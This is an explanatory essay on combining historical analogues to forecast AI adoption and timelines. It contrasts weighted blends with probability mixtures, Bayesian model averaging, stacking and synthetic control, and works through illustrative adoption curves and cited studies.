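# Blending or mixing historical analogues when forecasting advanced AI

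## Two ways to combine historical analogues

Forecasting by analogy means predicting the course of something new from the recorded course of something older that resembles it. For example, a forecaster could estimate how many workers will use artificial intelligence (AI) in 2035 from how many used personal computers when that technology was the same age. The older technology or event is called the analogue. Forecasters also call this method reference class forecasting, or taking an outside view. They contrast it with an inside view, which works from a detailed picture of how the new thing operates. Muehlhauser (2013) writes in *Model Combination and Adjustment* that an outside view does best when the analogue and the new case have similar causes, and that an inside view does best when forecasters understand the causes well and have few comparable cases.

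Some evidence for the method comes from research on forecasting conflicts. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) had experts predict the decisions that people made in eight conflicts. Unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. When experts supplied analogies and an administrator derived the forecast from them, accuracy rose to 46%. It reached 60% among experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more to begin with, and the study covered conflicts rather than technologies, so the results offer only limited encouragement for AI forecasting.

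AI has many candidate analogues and no agreed best one. Manheim (2020), in *Multitudinous outside views*, guesses that the economist Robin Hanson would class AI with supposedly game-changing technologies that have yet to attract much capital, while the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky might class it with a faster version of the evolution of intelligence. Manheim adds that a dozen AI researchers would supply at least another dozen classes. Muehlhauser's essay calls the resulting dispute "reference class tennis", in which each side declares its own class the right one and refuses to discuss it further. Both writers recommend using several analogues instead.

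The choice makes a large numerical difference. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, compare the adoption of four technologies, counting from the first usable product of each. For AI, they count from GPT-2, an early language model released in February 2019. Seven years later, 45% of employed Americans used generative AI for their jobs. Computers at work had reached 25% at that age and took sixteen years to reach AI's level. The internet had reached 42% after about six years. Electric motors, on a different measure, supplied only a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened. Estimates can also differ for a single analogue. Anthropic (2025), the AI company, reported that the internet took around five years to reach adoption rates that AI reached in two, whereas Esposito and Zhang find similar adoption of the two technologies at about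 the same age. Much of that gap probably comes from the starting date, since ChatGPT appeared almost four years after GPT-2.

Combining analogues into one forecast requires a few terms. A trajectory is the path of a quantity over time, such as the percentage of workers using a technology each year. A weight is a number that sets how much one analogue counts; weights are never negative, and they sum to one. A probability distribution gives the possible values of an uncertain quantity and the probability of each. Its mean is the sum of those values, each multiplied by its probability. Its median is the value with half the probability below it and half above. Its tails are the ranges of extreme values at either end, where outcomes are unlikely but often harmful.

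### The definitions

A blend rests on the assumption that AI is partly like each analogue. The forecaster averages the analogues' trajectories into one composite trajectory:

y(t) = Σ wᵢ yᵢ(t)

Here yᵢ(t) is the level that analogue i had reached t years after its start, and the weight wᵢ is the share of AI's course that resembles that analogue. If the internet and the computer each have a weight of one half, the blended forecast for use at work around year seven is (42 + 25) / 2, or about 34%. The survey figure for AI was 45%.

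Analogues can also be blended without arithmetic. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its risks, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to fifty years of computing in how it spreads, and holds that all three comparisons are true at once. Makrehchi also replaces the question of whether AI continues the old pattern or breaks with it ("Which is it?") with "Where are we on both curves?" The paper doesn't weight the comparisons, so it produces no numerical estimate.

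A mixture rests on a different assumption: AI will follow one of the analogues, and nobody yet knows which. The forecaster gives each analogue a probability and combines whole distributions:

F(y) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(y)

Fᵢ(y) is the probability that the outcome is at most y if analogue i is the right guide, and wᵢ is now the probability that analogue i is the right guide. Mixing works like a two-stage lottery. The first draw picks an analogue with probabilities wᵢ, and the second picks an outcome from that analogue's distribution.

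*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the popularity of weighted averages of single-figure forecasts to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, and the mixture, which statisticians call the linear opinion pool, at least to Stone in 1961. The two formulas look so alike that they are easy to confuse. A weight of 0.5 on the internet means in a blend that half of AI's course resembles the internet's, and in a mixture that there is an even chance the internet is the right guide. The choice between them depends on whether the analogues' causes act together or exclude one another.

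The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a mixture of this kind. In April and May 2026, a standing panel of AI experts forecast AI's impact on society by 2040 using Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks inventions by importance and names examples for each level. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to Level 8 (electricity), 24% to Level 9 (agriculture), and 11% to Level 10, which the survey illustrates with the rise of humans. The remaining 30% went to Level 7 (credit cards) or lower.

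### Two adoption curves

An invented example makes the difference easier to see; all its numbers are illustrative. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the last holdouts come in. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic,

y(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where m is the year in which half of the population has adopted and r sets how steeply the curve climbs. Suppose AI has two analogues with equal weights. The fast one reaches half adoption in year 10 and has a rate r of 0.4 a year. The slow one reaches half in year 40, with a rate of 0.15.

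For year 25, the exponent on the fast curve is −0.4 × 15 = −6, which gives 99.8% adoption. The exponent on the slow curve is 0.15 × 15 = 2.25, which gives 9.5%.

| Year | Fast analogue | Slow analogue | Blend | Mixture (equal chances) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.0% | 1.1% | 25.5% | 50.0% or 1.1% |
| 25 | 99.8% | 9.5% | 54.6% | 99.8% or 9.5% |
| 40 | 100.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 100.0% or 50.0% |
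| 60 | 100.0% | 95.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% or 95.3% |

The blended forecast for year 25 is therefore about 55%. The mixture gives equal chances to roughly 100% and roughly 10%, and no chance to anything near 55%. The blended trajectory also has a plateau that neither analogue had. It climbs to 50% by about year 18 and then almost stalls, reaching only 59% in year 30, because the fast curve has finished and the slow one has barely begun.

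### What the two forecasts share

The mean of the mixture in year 25 is 0.5 × 99.8% + 0.5 × 9.5%, which is again 54.6%. The two means match because a mixture's mean is the sum of each analogue's mean multiplied by its probability weight, and the same sum defines the blend. Wang and colleagues state generally that if μᵢ is the mean under analogue i, the mixture's mean is Σ wᵢ μᵢ. So a blend and a mixture with the same weights have the same mean whenever the outcome is a plain weighted sum of the analogues' outcomes. If a forecaster publishes only that mean, readers cannot tell which method was used.

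The medians can be far apart. With equal weights, the mixture has no single median, since any figure between 9.5% and 99.8% has half the probability on each side. Lowering the slow analogue's weight from 51% to 49% moves the mixture's median from 9.5% to 99.8%, while the blend shifts by less than two percentage points. The median of a two-humped mixture is therefore risky to report as a central forecast, meaning the single best guess.

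Spread is where the mixture carries its extra information. If σᵢ² is the variance of the outcome under analogue i (the average squared distance from its mean) and μ is the mixture's overall mean, then the variance of the mixture is

Σ wᵢ σᵢ² + Σ wᵢ (μᵢ − μ)²

The left-hand sum is the uncertainty that would remain if the forecaster knew the right analogue. The right-hand sum is the disagreement between the analogues, which a blend removes by averaging them. In the example the curves are exact, so the left-hand sum is zero, but the mixture still has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 45 percentage points, while the blend's is zero. The mixture also gives a 50% chance of adoption above 90%, which the blend rules out.

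Historical analogues are inexact, so a forecaster can represent each one as a probability distribution before combining them. Howerton and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, describe the two standard ways to combine distributions. Probability averaging averages the probabilities that the distributions give to each possible outcome, which produces a mixture. Quantile averaging averages the distributions' values at each percentile, such as their medians or their 90th percentiles, which produces a blend with its own spread. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call these vertical and horizontal averaging, because on a graph of cumulative probability the first averages the curves' heights and the second averages their horizontal positions. Both methods give a mean equal to the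 average of the original distributions' means.

Suppose the year in which half the population has adopted is normally distributed around year 10 for the fast analogue and year 40 for the slow one, each with a standard deviation of three years (illustrative again). Both methods give a mean of year 25. Quantile averaging gives one hump centred there, with a 90% chance that the date falls between years 20 and 30. Probability averaging gives two humps and less than one chance in a thousand that the date falls in that decade. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) shows the same contrast with a similar pair of normal curves, noting that quantile averaging keeps the components' common shape while probability averaging does not. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) points out that a quantile average is also sharper, meaning more concentrated; this is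 an advantage only if the concentration is warranted. Taylor and Meng report mixed results across applications on which method forecasts more accurately, and treat it as an empirical question.

### When the means part as well

Blending and mixing stop giving the same mean when the outcome is not linear in the weights, meaning it is not a plain weighted sum. The date of half adoption is an example. The blended adoption curve crosses 50% a little after year 18. In the mixture, adoption reaches 50% in either year 10 or year 40, with a mean of year 25. Blending the dates directly also gives year 25. Two forecasters can therefore blend the same analogues with the same weights and get dates almost seven years apart, because one averaged adoption levels and the other averaged dates.

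The expert panel's figures contain a larger gap. Among experts who answered both in 2025 and in 2026, the mean level on the Technological Richter Scale was 8.06. The scale is logarithmic. In the passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Silver borrows this feature from earthquakes, with each whole step standing for ten times the force. Taken literally, a level of 8.06 is about 1.15 times the impact of a Level 8 technology such as electricity. The mean impact under the experts' probabilities is 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100, or nearly 14 times Level 8, even if everything below Level 8 counts as zero. Four-fifths of that total comes from the 11% chance of Level 10. The factor of ten is a loose metaphor when applied to inventions, so the exact multiples are not reliable, but any steeply rising scale would also make the mean impact higher than the impact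 at the mean level.

### Planning for 55%

Suppose a government builds AI training places for 55% of the workforce, to be ready in year 25. If AI follows the fast analogue, there will be too few places, by about 45% of the workforce. If it follows the slow one, there will be nearly six times as many as needed.

Building for 55% may still be the least bad plan if the government must fix the size now and can never revise it. If the loss from a mistake grows with the square of its size, the mean is the best single figure to build for, and the expected loss at 55% is half of what it would be at either extreme. But few plans are that rigid. A government that knew it faced 10% or 100% could build for 10%, secure the land and teachers needed to expand, and revise the odds as early adoption figures came in. A government given only the 55% figure would have no reason to do this.

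Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give similar advice about forecasts of artificial general intelligence (systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). They suggest that decision-makers try to understand the rival models of technological change behind the forecasts instead of averaging them, and prepare for a range of futures. Some of the forecasters they describe expect such systems by the late 2020s or early 2030s from continued scaling alone. Others think current methods need radical changes, which could push the date into the 2050s or later. The average of those dates is around 2040, when the first group expects the technology to be about a decade old and the second expects it not to exist yet.

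## Deciding whether the weights are shares or probabilities

A forecaster who calls AI "60% like electricity and 40% like the internet" may be describing AI's make-up, in which case the percentages are shares and call for a blend. But the forecaster may instead be unsure which analogue fits, and then the percentages are probabilities and call for a mixture. A few test questions usually show which the forecaster means.

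One way to tell whether the weights are probabilities or shares is to ask whether enough evidence would drive one of them to 100%. If the forecaster could read a complete history of AI written in 2080, weights that expressed only ignorance would shift entirely to one analogue. Weights that described AI's make-up would just become more exact, perhaps 57% and 43%.

The weights are shares if someone could observe the parts side by side. For example, a statistician could find fast AI adoption at an accountancy firm and slow adoption at a building site in the same week. If the parts are a world where AI followed electricity and one where it followed the internet, the weights are probabilities, because nobody could observe both.

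The weights are shares if the forecaster would count a result halfway between the analogues as a success, since a blend predicts such a result. If the forecaster would instead be surprised and conclude that neither analogue was the right guide, the weights are probabilities in a mixture.

Whether the weights are shares or probabilities depends on the quantity being forecast as well as on the analogues. The weights on the same two analogues could be shares in a forecast of adoption and probabilities in a forecast of when some capability arrives.

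### A national total and a threshold

A blend is literally right when the quantity is a total over parts that behave differently. Suppose a country has 100 million workers. Sectors that follow the fast curve from the earlier example employ 40 million of them, and sectors that follow the slow curve employ 60 million (all these numbers are illustrative). In year 25, 99.8% of the first group use AI, or 39.9 million people, and so do 9.5% of the second group, or 5.7 million. National adoption is therefore 45.6%, which is exactly what the blend formula gives:

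0.4 × 99.8% + 0.6 × 9.5% = 45.6%

The weights here are employment shares, which a statistical office can count. They are shares of workers because the forecast is about workers, and a forecast about output would need shares of output. The shares can also change. If the fast sectors grew to employ half the workforce by year 25, national adoption would be 54.6%. A forecaster who doesn't know which curve the building trade will follow needs to average that sector's possible curves by their probabilities before applying its employment share.

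A mixture is right when the future could take one of several distinct paths. For example, AI may automate its own research to the point where progress sustains itself, or its self-improvements may level off. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first path, in which an AI project becomes advanced enough to start a series of self-improvements that doesn't level off.

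A series shows why averaging fails here. Suppose an improvement of size 1 makes possible another of size k, which makes possible another of size k², and so on. If k is less than 1, the improvements add up to 1 / (1 − k). If k is 1 or more, they add up without limit until something outside the model, such as a shortage of chips, stops them. Suppose k is equally likely to be 0.6 or 1.2 (illustrative again). The total is either 2.5 or unlimited. A forecaster who averages the two values of k gets 0.9 and a total of 10, which is wrong in both cases.

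The fork comes from the threshold at k = 1, so it can arise even though research can be partly automated and k can take any value. The test questions also point to a mixture, because enough evidence would move the probability of self-sustaining progress to 0% or 100%, and the world will get only one of the two histories.

### Rival reference classes

Forecasters of AI came to this issue through a dispute over whether historical analogies could be used at all. On a futurist mailing list in October 2005, Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that an outside view needs past cases that are close to independent draws from a single distribution, and that AI has none. He wrote that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what the answer should be, so there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. Hanson (2005) replied under the same title that statistical analysis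 is possible on any dataset, and that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He compared this to simple linear models often beating human intuition, even though the world isn't linear.

By 2010, people had proposed at least three reference classes. Hanson used the great accelerations in growth. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* presents history as a series of abrupt shifts from one economic era to another. Hanson had extrapolated from the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry that the next era's economy would double every week to month. A LessWrong participant put AI in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, with a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a reference class, he would choose the origin of life and the emergence of human design.

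Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, complained that only the outcome could settle which analogue was right. If one AI rapidly improved itself, people would say afterwards that AI had been like the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would say it had been like farming, and if nothing happened, like a failed prophecy. A mixture also treats analogues as alternatives, one of which will turn out to fit. But Yudkowsky gave them no probabilities and preferred to reason about causes. In the comments, Hanson objected to the charge that he was trying to end the discussion, and said the real issue was how well grounded each side's abstractions were.

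*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* lists processes with different growth curves, including chess programs, human evolution, computer chips and scientific publishing. Yudkowsky says these cases don't compete, because they are all true at once and must be informative about different parts of a more complicated growth function. He also rejects treating AI's growth curve as a draw from a pool of past curves. That is a good objection to a mixture whose weights are simple counts. If three out of four past technologies spread slowly, it doesn't follow that AI has a 75% chance of doing so. The probability weight should depend on reasons to think AI shares the causes that made those technologies slow.

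Yudkowsky's remedy was a causal model that would reproduce all the historical curves. For chess programs, it would relate playing strength to computing power and the hours programmers spent on the software. A good model of this kind would make blending and mixing unnecessary. But *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data, and AI forecasters have little data.

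Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* proposes using several analogues instead of relying on one. The forecaster weights each analogue by its relevance, then adjusts the result for anything the analogues leave out. The essay quotes Hanson denying that he meant to claim one true analogy and dismiss the rest. Its example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city from online reviews, a friend's opinion and one's usual taste in food. These clues don't exclude each other, so combining them is closer to blending than to mixing. Muehlhauser says he chose the term "model combination" over "model averaging" deliberately, but he leaves the explanation to a linked paper on machine learning. He doesn't discuss whether AI's historical analogues exclude each other.

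### What Bayesian model averaging assumes

The linked paper builds on a short note about Bayesian model averaging, the standard statistical method for weighting models by their probability. The method gives each model a starting probability and raises or lowers it according to how well the model predicted the data. Its forecast is a mixture:

P(new observation | data) = Σ P(new observation | model h) × P(model h | data)

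The computer scientist Pedro Domingos found that Bayesian model averaging did worst in a comparison on benchmark data, and he suspected a flaw in the method. Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that the method was sound but that Domingos had used it for the wrong purpose. Bayesian model averaging assumes that exactly one of the hypotheses generated all the data, and Minka calls it "soft model selection". The weights are spread out only because the data cannot yet distinguish the hypotheses, and they concentrate on one hypothesis as more data arrive.

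Minka illustrates this with three overlapping circles. The task is to label points on a plane, and the correct label is "o" for any point inside at least two circles and "x" for any other point. Each of the three hypotheses uses a single circle and labels a point "o" if it falls inside that circle. All three are wrong, with almost equal error rates, but a majority vote among them labels every point correctly. Because the circles are not quite symmetrical, the top one fits the data slightly better, and Bayesian model averaging gradually gives it all the weight. The method therefore becomes less accurate with more data. Minka says this would happen even if the hypotheses had error rates of 20% and 19.99%.

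Weight can shift quickly to a slightly more accurate model as examples accumulate. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, 2011), the paper that Muehlhauser linked to, compares a model that labels 95 out of 100 examples correctly with one that labels 94 correctly. The usual formula gives the first model 17 times as much weight. With 1,000 examples at the same accuracies, the ratio would be more than two trillion to one.

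Minka's remedy keeps the Bayesian method but assumes that some weighted combination of the circles, rather than a single circle, generated the data. Each hypothesis is now a set of shares, such as (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) or (½, ¼, ¼), and the data determine how probable each set is. In the circle problem, the method converges on equal shares. The result is a mixture of blends, in which the shares describe the thing itself and the probabilities describe uncertainty about the shares.

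The same error could occur in the workforce example. National adoption is always 40% of the way from the slow curve up to the fast one, so both curves are wrong but the slow one is nearer. Suppose a forecaster mixes the two curves and allows the same margin of error around each. Each new year of data will tend to favour the slow curve, and its probability will approach 100%. The forecast for year 25 will approach 9.5%, when the true figure is 45.6%. A forecaster who averaged over possible shares would instead converge on 40% for the fast curve and 60% for the slow one, and the forecast would approach the true figure.

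### When no listed model is true

Historical analogues are never exact, so the important case for AI is the one in which every model on the list is wrong. *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking* (Clarke, 2003) uses simulated data to compare Bayesian averaging with stacking in this case. Stacking chooses weights so that the combined models predict well on data left out when fitting them. It treats the weights as shares of a blend and doesn't assume that any model is true.

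In the opening example, three candidate models each predicted an outcome from three variables, with no variable in common. Clarke generated 100 observations from a known true model and measured how far each method's estimates were from the truth. Lower numbers are better:

| True model | Bayesian averaging | Stacking |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three candidates | 0.03 | 0.043 |
| Variables from all three candidates | 0.56 | 0.45 |
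| Variables from two candidates, plus one new variable | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Variables from one candidate, plus two new variables | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Bayesian averaging did better than stacking when one candidate was true, and worse when the truth drew on several. It also did slightly better in the last case, even though no candidate was true. Clarke attributes this to the new variables in that case acting like random noise, which Bayesian averaging handles well.

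Small differences between the true model and the listed ones could matter. In another test, Clarke raised two of the true model's three variables to the powers 0.8 and 1.2 instead of 1. With one list of candidates, the error was 6.25 for Bayesian averaging and 4.53 for the best version of stacking. With a list of more similar candidates, the errors were almost equal, at 6.25 and 6.17. Bayesian averaging was also competitive with stacking when the list was rich and the listed models could approximate the missing term. So a mixture can do well even if none of its analogues is exactly right, as long as the truth is close to one of them rather than between them. Clarke suggests starting with stacking on a broad list, using the results to narrow the list, and switching to Bayesian averaging once the remaining models are close to the truth.

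Monteith and colleagues tested Minka's remedy on real data. They took 50 public data sets and trained ten decision trees on each. (A decision tree classifies a case by asking a series of simple questions about it.) They then compared several ways of combining the trees. For Minka's method, they tried 59,049 different sets of weights and averaged over those sets according to their probability. Average accuracy was:

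| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 81.6% |
| A single tree | 82.4% |
| Bagging (trees trained on random resamples, with equal votes) | 82.8% |
| Boosting (later trees concentrate on earlier mistakes) | 83.6% |
| Bayesian combination, evenly spaced weights | 83.9% |
| Bayesian combination, weights drawn at random and refined | 84.0% |

The differences are small, and two data sets produce about 70% of the gap between Bayesian averaging and bagging. But both versions of Bayesian combination also came out significantly ahead of Bayesian averaging in a comparison of ranks, which a few extreme results hardly affect. Their lead over boosting was not significant.

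Monteith and colleagues also built a test in which selecting one model was the right strategy. They used a neural network made of several overlapping grids, and a target that one grid could reproduce exactly. Bayesian averaging had an error of 0.006, against 0.071 for bagging. On a wavy surface, Bayesian averaging had an error of 0.270, against 0.018 for a Bayesian method that trained the grids to work together. How well Bayesian averaging did therefore depended on whether a single grid could reproduce the target.

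These experiments can't show that a blend of electricity and the internet will forecast AI better than a mixture would. The methods could learn their weights from many examples with known answers, whereas AI has only one, unfinished history. But the reason mixtures failed in the experiments also applies to AI. A mixture goes wrong when the truth lies between the analogues and there is enough data for one of them to get all the weight.

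### Can more than one model be right?

A commenter on *Model Combination and Adjustment* objected, "What does more than one model being correct mean?" If one curve gives 99.8% national adoption in year 25 and the other gives 9.5%, they can't both be correct.

The commenter also suggested an answer. The process might be a sum of smaller processes, each with its own model. The fast and slow curves contradict each other if both forecast national adoption, but not if one forecasts adoption in accountancy and the other in construction. Or every model might be wrong, with some combination of them closer to the truth than any one alone, as with Minka's circles. Models that contradict each other can therefore still be combined if they describe different parts of the subject or if their errors partly cancel.

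The commenter pointed out that if one model is right, a forecaster who assumes the models are exclusive will find it sooner, because none of the starting probability goes to combinations. But each exclusive model is also a combination, in which that model has a share of 100% and the rest have zero. A forecaster who can't decide between the two assumptions can therefore include every combination and give extra probability to the exclusive ones.

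### A family that joins the two methods

In research on grouping data, Gruhl and Erosheva (2014) observe that belonging to exactly one group is a special case of belonging to several at once. Heller, Williamson and Ghahramani, in *Statistical Models for Partial Membership*, distinguish standard mixtures, which put each item in only one group, from models that allow fractional membership.

The forecaster can treat the historical analogues' shares w₁, w₂ and so on as unknown and give them a probability distribution. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of non-negative numbers that sum to one. Monteith and colleagues used it to draw the random weights in their second version. The distribution takes two inputs, the average shares p and a number a, called the concentration, that sets how closely the actual shares cluster around those averages.

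When a is close to zero, one analogue almost certainly has a share of nearly 100%. The probability that it is analogue i is pᵢ, so the forecast is a mixture. When a is very large, the shares are almost certainly close to p, so the forecast is a blend. A forecaster who thinks AI will be partly like each analogue, but doesn't know in what proportions, would use a value in between.

The effect on the spread of the forecast follows from three standard properties of the Dirichlet distribution:

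- the mean of wᵢ is pᵢ
- the variance of wᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (a + 1)
- the covariance of wᵢ and wⱼ, which measures how they vary together, is −pᵢpⱼ / (a + 1)

Let the outcome be Y = Σ wᵢyᵢ, where yᵢ is the value for analogue i. The variance of such a sum is the sum of yᵢ² times each variance, plus yᵢyⱼ times the covariance for every ordered pair of different analogues. Substituting the values above and collecting terms gives

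Var(Y) = [Σ pᵢyᵢ² − (Σ pᵢyᵢ)²] / (a + 1)

The bracketed expression is the variance between the analogues, which is the full variance of a mixture when each curve is exact. The concentration divides that variance by a + 1 and leaves the mean unchanged.

For the fast and slow curves in year 25, with average shares of one half, the mean is 54.6% whatever the value of a. The rest of the forecast changes a great deal:

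| Concentration a | Standard deviation | Chance of adoption above 90% | Shape of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 45 points | 50% | Two spikes, at 9.5% and 99.8% |
| 1 | 32 points | 21% | Highest at the two ends |
| 2 | 26 points | 11% | Flat |
| 9 | 14 points | 0.2% | One hump in the middle |
| Very large | Near 0 | Near 0% | One spike, at 54.6% |

Tail risk is far more sensitive to a than the standard deviation is. As a rises from 1 to 9, the standard deviation falls by a little more than half, while the chance of adoption above 90% falls about a hundredfold.

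The forecaster has to choose a mostly by judgement. AI will have only one set of actual shares, and a single set reveals little about how much the shares could have varied. One way to make the choice more concrete is to ask how likely it is that two sectors picked at random will follow the same analogue. Suppose that each sector, once the shares are fixed, follows analogue i with probability wᵢ, independently of the others. The chance that two sectors match is then

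s = q + (1 − q) / (a + 1), where q = Σ pᵢ²

With two analogues and average shares of one half, q is 0.5. A forecaster who is certain that all sectors will move together has s = 100%, which gives a = 0 and a mixture. An s of 75% gives a = 1, and an s of 55% gives a = 9. A forecaster who thinks the sectors' paths are independent has s = 50%, which corresponds to a blend.

For any value of a, the shares are never negative and sum to one, so every year-25 forecast in the table must lie between 9.5% and 99.8%. A forecaster who thinks AI could spread more slowly than both analogues has to add that possibility separately.

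## Building a blended forecast

A blend suits a quantity whose parts can follow different analogues at the same time, such as national adoption. To build one, the forecaster chooses the analogues, lines up their starting dates, decides what to average, sets each one's share, checks the fit against AI's record so far, and projects the result forward. The example again uses the fast and slow curves, and all its numbers are illustrative.

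### Choosing and aligning the analogues

A few close analogues are better than many loose ones. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2020), a guide to a widely used method for building weighted averages of comparison cases, warns that even when the cases are very unlike the new one, their average can still match it closely. Every extra case also makes it easier to match a short early record by luck.

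In *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series*, Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva (2014) review research on forecasting new products and point out a survivor bias, since only products that succeeded have long enough histories to use. A blend of electricity, the computer and the internet cannot forecast that AI will stall, because none of them did. Old analogues have complete histories, but they spread under different market conditions. They add that for radical innovations, the chance of finding an analogue with a similar pattern may be so low that forecasting by analogy is inadvisable. AI may be one of those innovations, so a forecaster should treat any blend as rough.

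To align the analogues, the forecaster counts years from the same kind of event for every technology, such as the first usable product or the year in which 1% of workers used it. The choice of event matters because many technologies spread very slowly at first. In the review, "really new" consumer durables took ten years on average to take off. Counting from take-off instead of from the first product can therefore shift an analogue by a decade, and the shift will differ between analogues.

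### What to average

A blended forecast depends on what is averaged. In the opening section, with equal shares, averaging the two half-adoption dates gave year 25, while averaging the curves point by point gave about year 18 and a plateau. A forecaster could just as defensibly average the logarithms of the dates, which treats every doubling of the wait as the same step. They could also average speeds (one divided by the date) or log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of adopters to non-adopters).

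| What the forecaster averages | Year of half adoption | Adoption in year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | 16 | 98% |
| Adoption levels | 18 | 59% |
| Log-odds of adoption | 18 | 96% |
| Logarithms of the dates | 20 | 94% |
| Dates | 25 | 80% |

(The rows for speeds, logarithms and dates also average the two rates r, which gives 0.275.) The analogues and shares are the same in every row, but the half-adoption date varies by nine years and adoption in year 30 varies by almost 40 percentage points.

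A mixture of forecasts stays the same whichever scale the forecaster uses. If it gives even chances to reaching half adoption in year 10 and in year 40, those chances are the same in years, logarithms of years or speeds. The choice of scale matters only if the forecaster reduces the mixture to a mean, because averaging the dates gives year 25 while averaging the speeds gives year 16.

Kellogg, Mogstad and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Matching and Synthetic Control to Tradeoff Biases From Extrapolation and Interpolation*, prove a result that helps with choosing the scale. Let g be the function that turns a technology's traits x into its outcome. If a blend matches AI's traits exactly, its remaining error is

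g(Σ wᵢxᵢ) − Σ wᵢ g(xᵢ)

This is interpolation bias, the difference between the outcome for a technology with average traits and the average of the analogues' outcomes. It disappears if g is linear, meaning that equal steps in the traits always produce equal steps in the outcome. Kellogg and colleagues call linearity a restrictive assumption about an unknown function.

Suppose the only relevant trait is how much firms must reorganise to use a technology. The fast analogue scores 0, the slow one scores 1 and AI scores 0.5. If the half-adoption date and the rate both change in proportion to the score, AI will reach half adoption in year 25 and 80% adoption in year 30. Averaging the analogues' dates and rates gives the same answer. Averaging their adoption levels gives 59% in year 30, which is 21 percentage points too low, even though the blend has the same trait score as AI.

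The right scale for averaging depends on why AI falls between its analogues. If some sectors follow one analogue's adoption curve and the rest follow the other's, national adoption is by definition a weighted sum of the two curves, so the forecaster should average levels. If AI is an in-between technology in every sector, dates and rates are better candidates for averaging.

### Setting the shares

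Some shares come from statistics, like the employment shares in the workforce example. Otherwise the forecaster can fit them to AI's early record with synthetic control, the method that Abadie's guide describes. The method chooses the shares that minimise

Σₕ vₕ (xₕ − Σᵢ wᵢxₕᵢ)²

where every wᵢ is at least zero and the wᵢ sum to one. Here xₕ is AI's value for characteristic h, xₕᵢ is analogue i's value, and vₕ sets how much that characteristic counts. The characteristics can include early adoption figures and traits such as the cost per user. The forecast for later years is the usual blend with the fitted shares.

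Abadie offers two ways to set vₕ. The simpler way is to divide one by the characteristic's variance, so that the units of measurement don't matter. The other is to split the early record in two, fit the shares on the first part for many values of vₕ, and keep the values that best predict the second part.

The formula should include traits even when adoption figures are available. *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods* (2019) notes that matching early outcomes alone cannot guarantee that the blend resembles the new case in any other respect. Adoption of a chatbot subscription and a factory motor could be similar for five years and then diverge because the motor requires new buildings.

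Economists developed synthetic control to estimate the effect of a past event. Abadie's main example is German reunification in 1990. A blend of 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands closely tracked West Germany's income per person from 1960 to 1990. Eleven other countries received no weight. After 1990, the blend estimates what West Germany's income per person would have been without reunification, and the gap between that estimate and the actual figure is the estimated effect.

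Using the method to forecast AI extends it, because there is no event to evaluate and the blend itself becomes the forecast. The countries in the German study lived through the same years, so the same booms and recessions moved their incomes together, and Abadie says synthetic controls are designed to exploit that common movement. This advantage is lost when blending electric motors and the internet, which spread about a century apart, because aligning them by age doesn't give them common shocks.

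To see the fitting at work, suppose surveys find that 7% of workers use AI in year 6, 13% in year 8 and 21% in year 10. Those are close to the figures that the workforce example would produce, with 40% of workers in fast sectors. Minimising the squared gaps gives the fast analogue a share of 40.5% and the slow one 59.5%:

| Year | Fast analogue | Slow analogue | AI | Fitted blend | Single S-curve |
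|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16.8% | 0.6% | 7% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 8 | 31.0% | 0.8% | 13% | 13.0% | 12.6% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 1.1% | 21% | 20.9% | 21.1% |
| 25 | 99.8% | 9.5% | Unknown | 46.1% | 96.6% |

The last column shows an ordinary logistic curve with a rate of 0.31 that reaches half adoption a little after year 14. It also fits every survey to within half a percentage point, but its forecast for year 25 is more than twice the blend's. We can't tell from the surveys whether AI is spreading through two kinds of sector at different speeds or through all of them at one intermediate speed. The two forecasts would be 19 percentage points apart by year 15, so a few more years of data would make it much easier to tell which is right.

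The starting date can matter just as much. If the forecaster sets AI's starting date four years later, the same surveys fall in years 2, 4 and 6, when the fast analogue stood at 3.9%, 8.3% and 16.8%. AI is then ahead of both analogues at each of those ages, so the fast analogue gets a share of 100%, and the forecast for the same calendar year rises from 46% to 99%.

### Checking the fit

Abadie lists conditions under which synthetic control is a suitable tool. In outline:

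- The comparison cases resemble the new one, and none suffered a large shock that would have spared it.
- The event did not affect the comparison cases, and nobody reacted to it in advance.
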